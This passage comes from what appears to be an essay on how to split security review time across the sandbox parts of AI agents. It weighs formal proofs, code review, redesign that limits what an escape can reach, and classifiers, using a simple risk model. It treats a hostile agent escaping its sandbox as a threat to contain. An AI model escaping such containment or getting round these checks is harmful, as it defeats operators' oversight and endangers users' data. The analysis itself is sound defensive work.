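In the allocation model, an hour of review removes a percentage of the remaining risk, while a proof rules out a whole class of failure within its assumptions. The proofs cover only single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor design that few servers use. They don't cover faulty hardware or parts of a library that the tests never call. A hypervisor runs many threads at once, so the method would need extending before it could cover one.

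Others are working on some of these gaps. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, the processor family most servers use. Proofcraft (2026) completed a proof that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, keeps applications isolated from one another on 64-bit Arm processors. The original verification of seL4 took 20 person-years, but it established that the kernel does everything its specification requires, which is much harder than proving that a program never crashes.

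In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) would rather have an AI model prove its code correct than have people review it, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* suggests that security may no longer depend on racing to patch the next flaw. Galois works in formal verification, so it stands to benefit if people accept that conclusion.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) accept that AI has made proofs much easier to produce but argue that the hard part is now deciding what to prove. For Cowork's proxy, the useful property was that a user's files could go only to that user's account. Anyone who had thought to write that down would have noticed the problem without a proof.

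*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends first verifying widely used programs of under 200,000 lines. A company's own proxy is small enough but has only one user, so the company would have to pay the full cost of the proof. A proof may still be worthwhile for the few hundred lines that control what leaves the sandbox, and reviewers could then spend their time checking whether the rule those lines enforce is the right one.

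### Three competing priorities

Anthropic's engineers concentrated their review on the newer parts they had built around gVisor and seccomp. The model supports this when new code has a high p and a high k, which it usually does. But focusing on new code can miss an old product used for a new purpose, such as Artifactory at OpenAI.

People who treat agent security as a systems problem would assume that the model may turn hostile, and would limit what it can do. This reduces L and removes routes that an attacker could use, which helps no matter which component fails. But tight limits also make an agent less useful, and every new rule needs enforcement code, which then needs review.

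Better classifiers and better-behaved models reduce the number of attacks that reach any boundary. If they halved every p, the expected loss in the example would fall from 3.6 to 1.8 after the same review. Only limiting what an escape can reach reduced the loss more, and it helped with just one component. Classifiers and alignment may also be the only protection when the harmful action uses access that the agent needs for its work. But their benefit is least certain against a persistent attacker, and a new model that behaves worse than the last would raise every p at once.

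These priorities compete more for money than for the same people's time, because a reviewer who can find flaws in a proxy usually can't retrain a model. A company that buys its model can only choose between the versions on offer, so its realistic choice is between reviewing its custom code and redesigning the system to limit the damage. In the example, redesign deserved a large share of the time, even though that left less for review.

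### Looking only where people have found flaws

A company that estimates p from its past failures can get it wrong, because people find flaws where they look. Suppose two components each contain ten flaws that are equally hard to find, and 30 hours of reviewing either one would find about six. The company starts with the first component. It now has six flaws on record there and none in the second, so it spends the next 30 hours on the first again and finds two or three more, when the same hours on the second would have found about six.

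Past failures are still useful evidence. The same types of flaw recur in OpenClaw, which is a good reason to look for similar mistakes after each report. A clean record is much weaker evidence. Roughly 60 similar systems would have to face serious attacks for a year without failure before the record alone justified a p below 0.05.

The comparison is fairer if the company records the hours spent on each component, including hours when reviewers found nothing. It can also set aside some time for parts that nobody has examined. In the original example, moving 10 of the 100 hours to the hypervisor raises the expected loss from about 3.6 to 3.7. If reviewers then found that the hypervisor's p was 0.30 and its k 0.01, the company could reassign the remaining hours and avoid a loss of about 5.8. The check would be worth making even if the chance of such a finding were only 3%.
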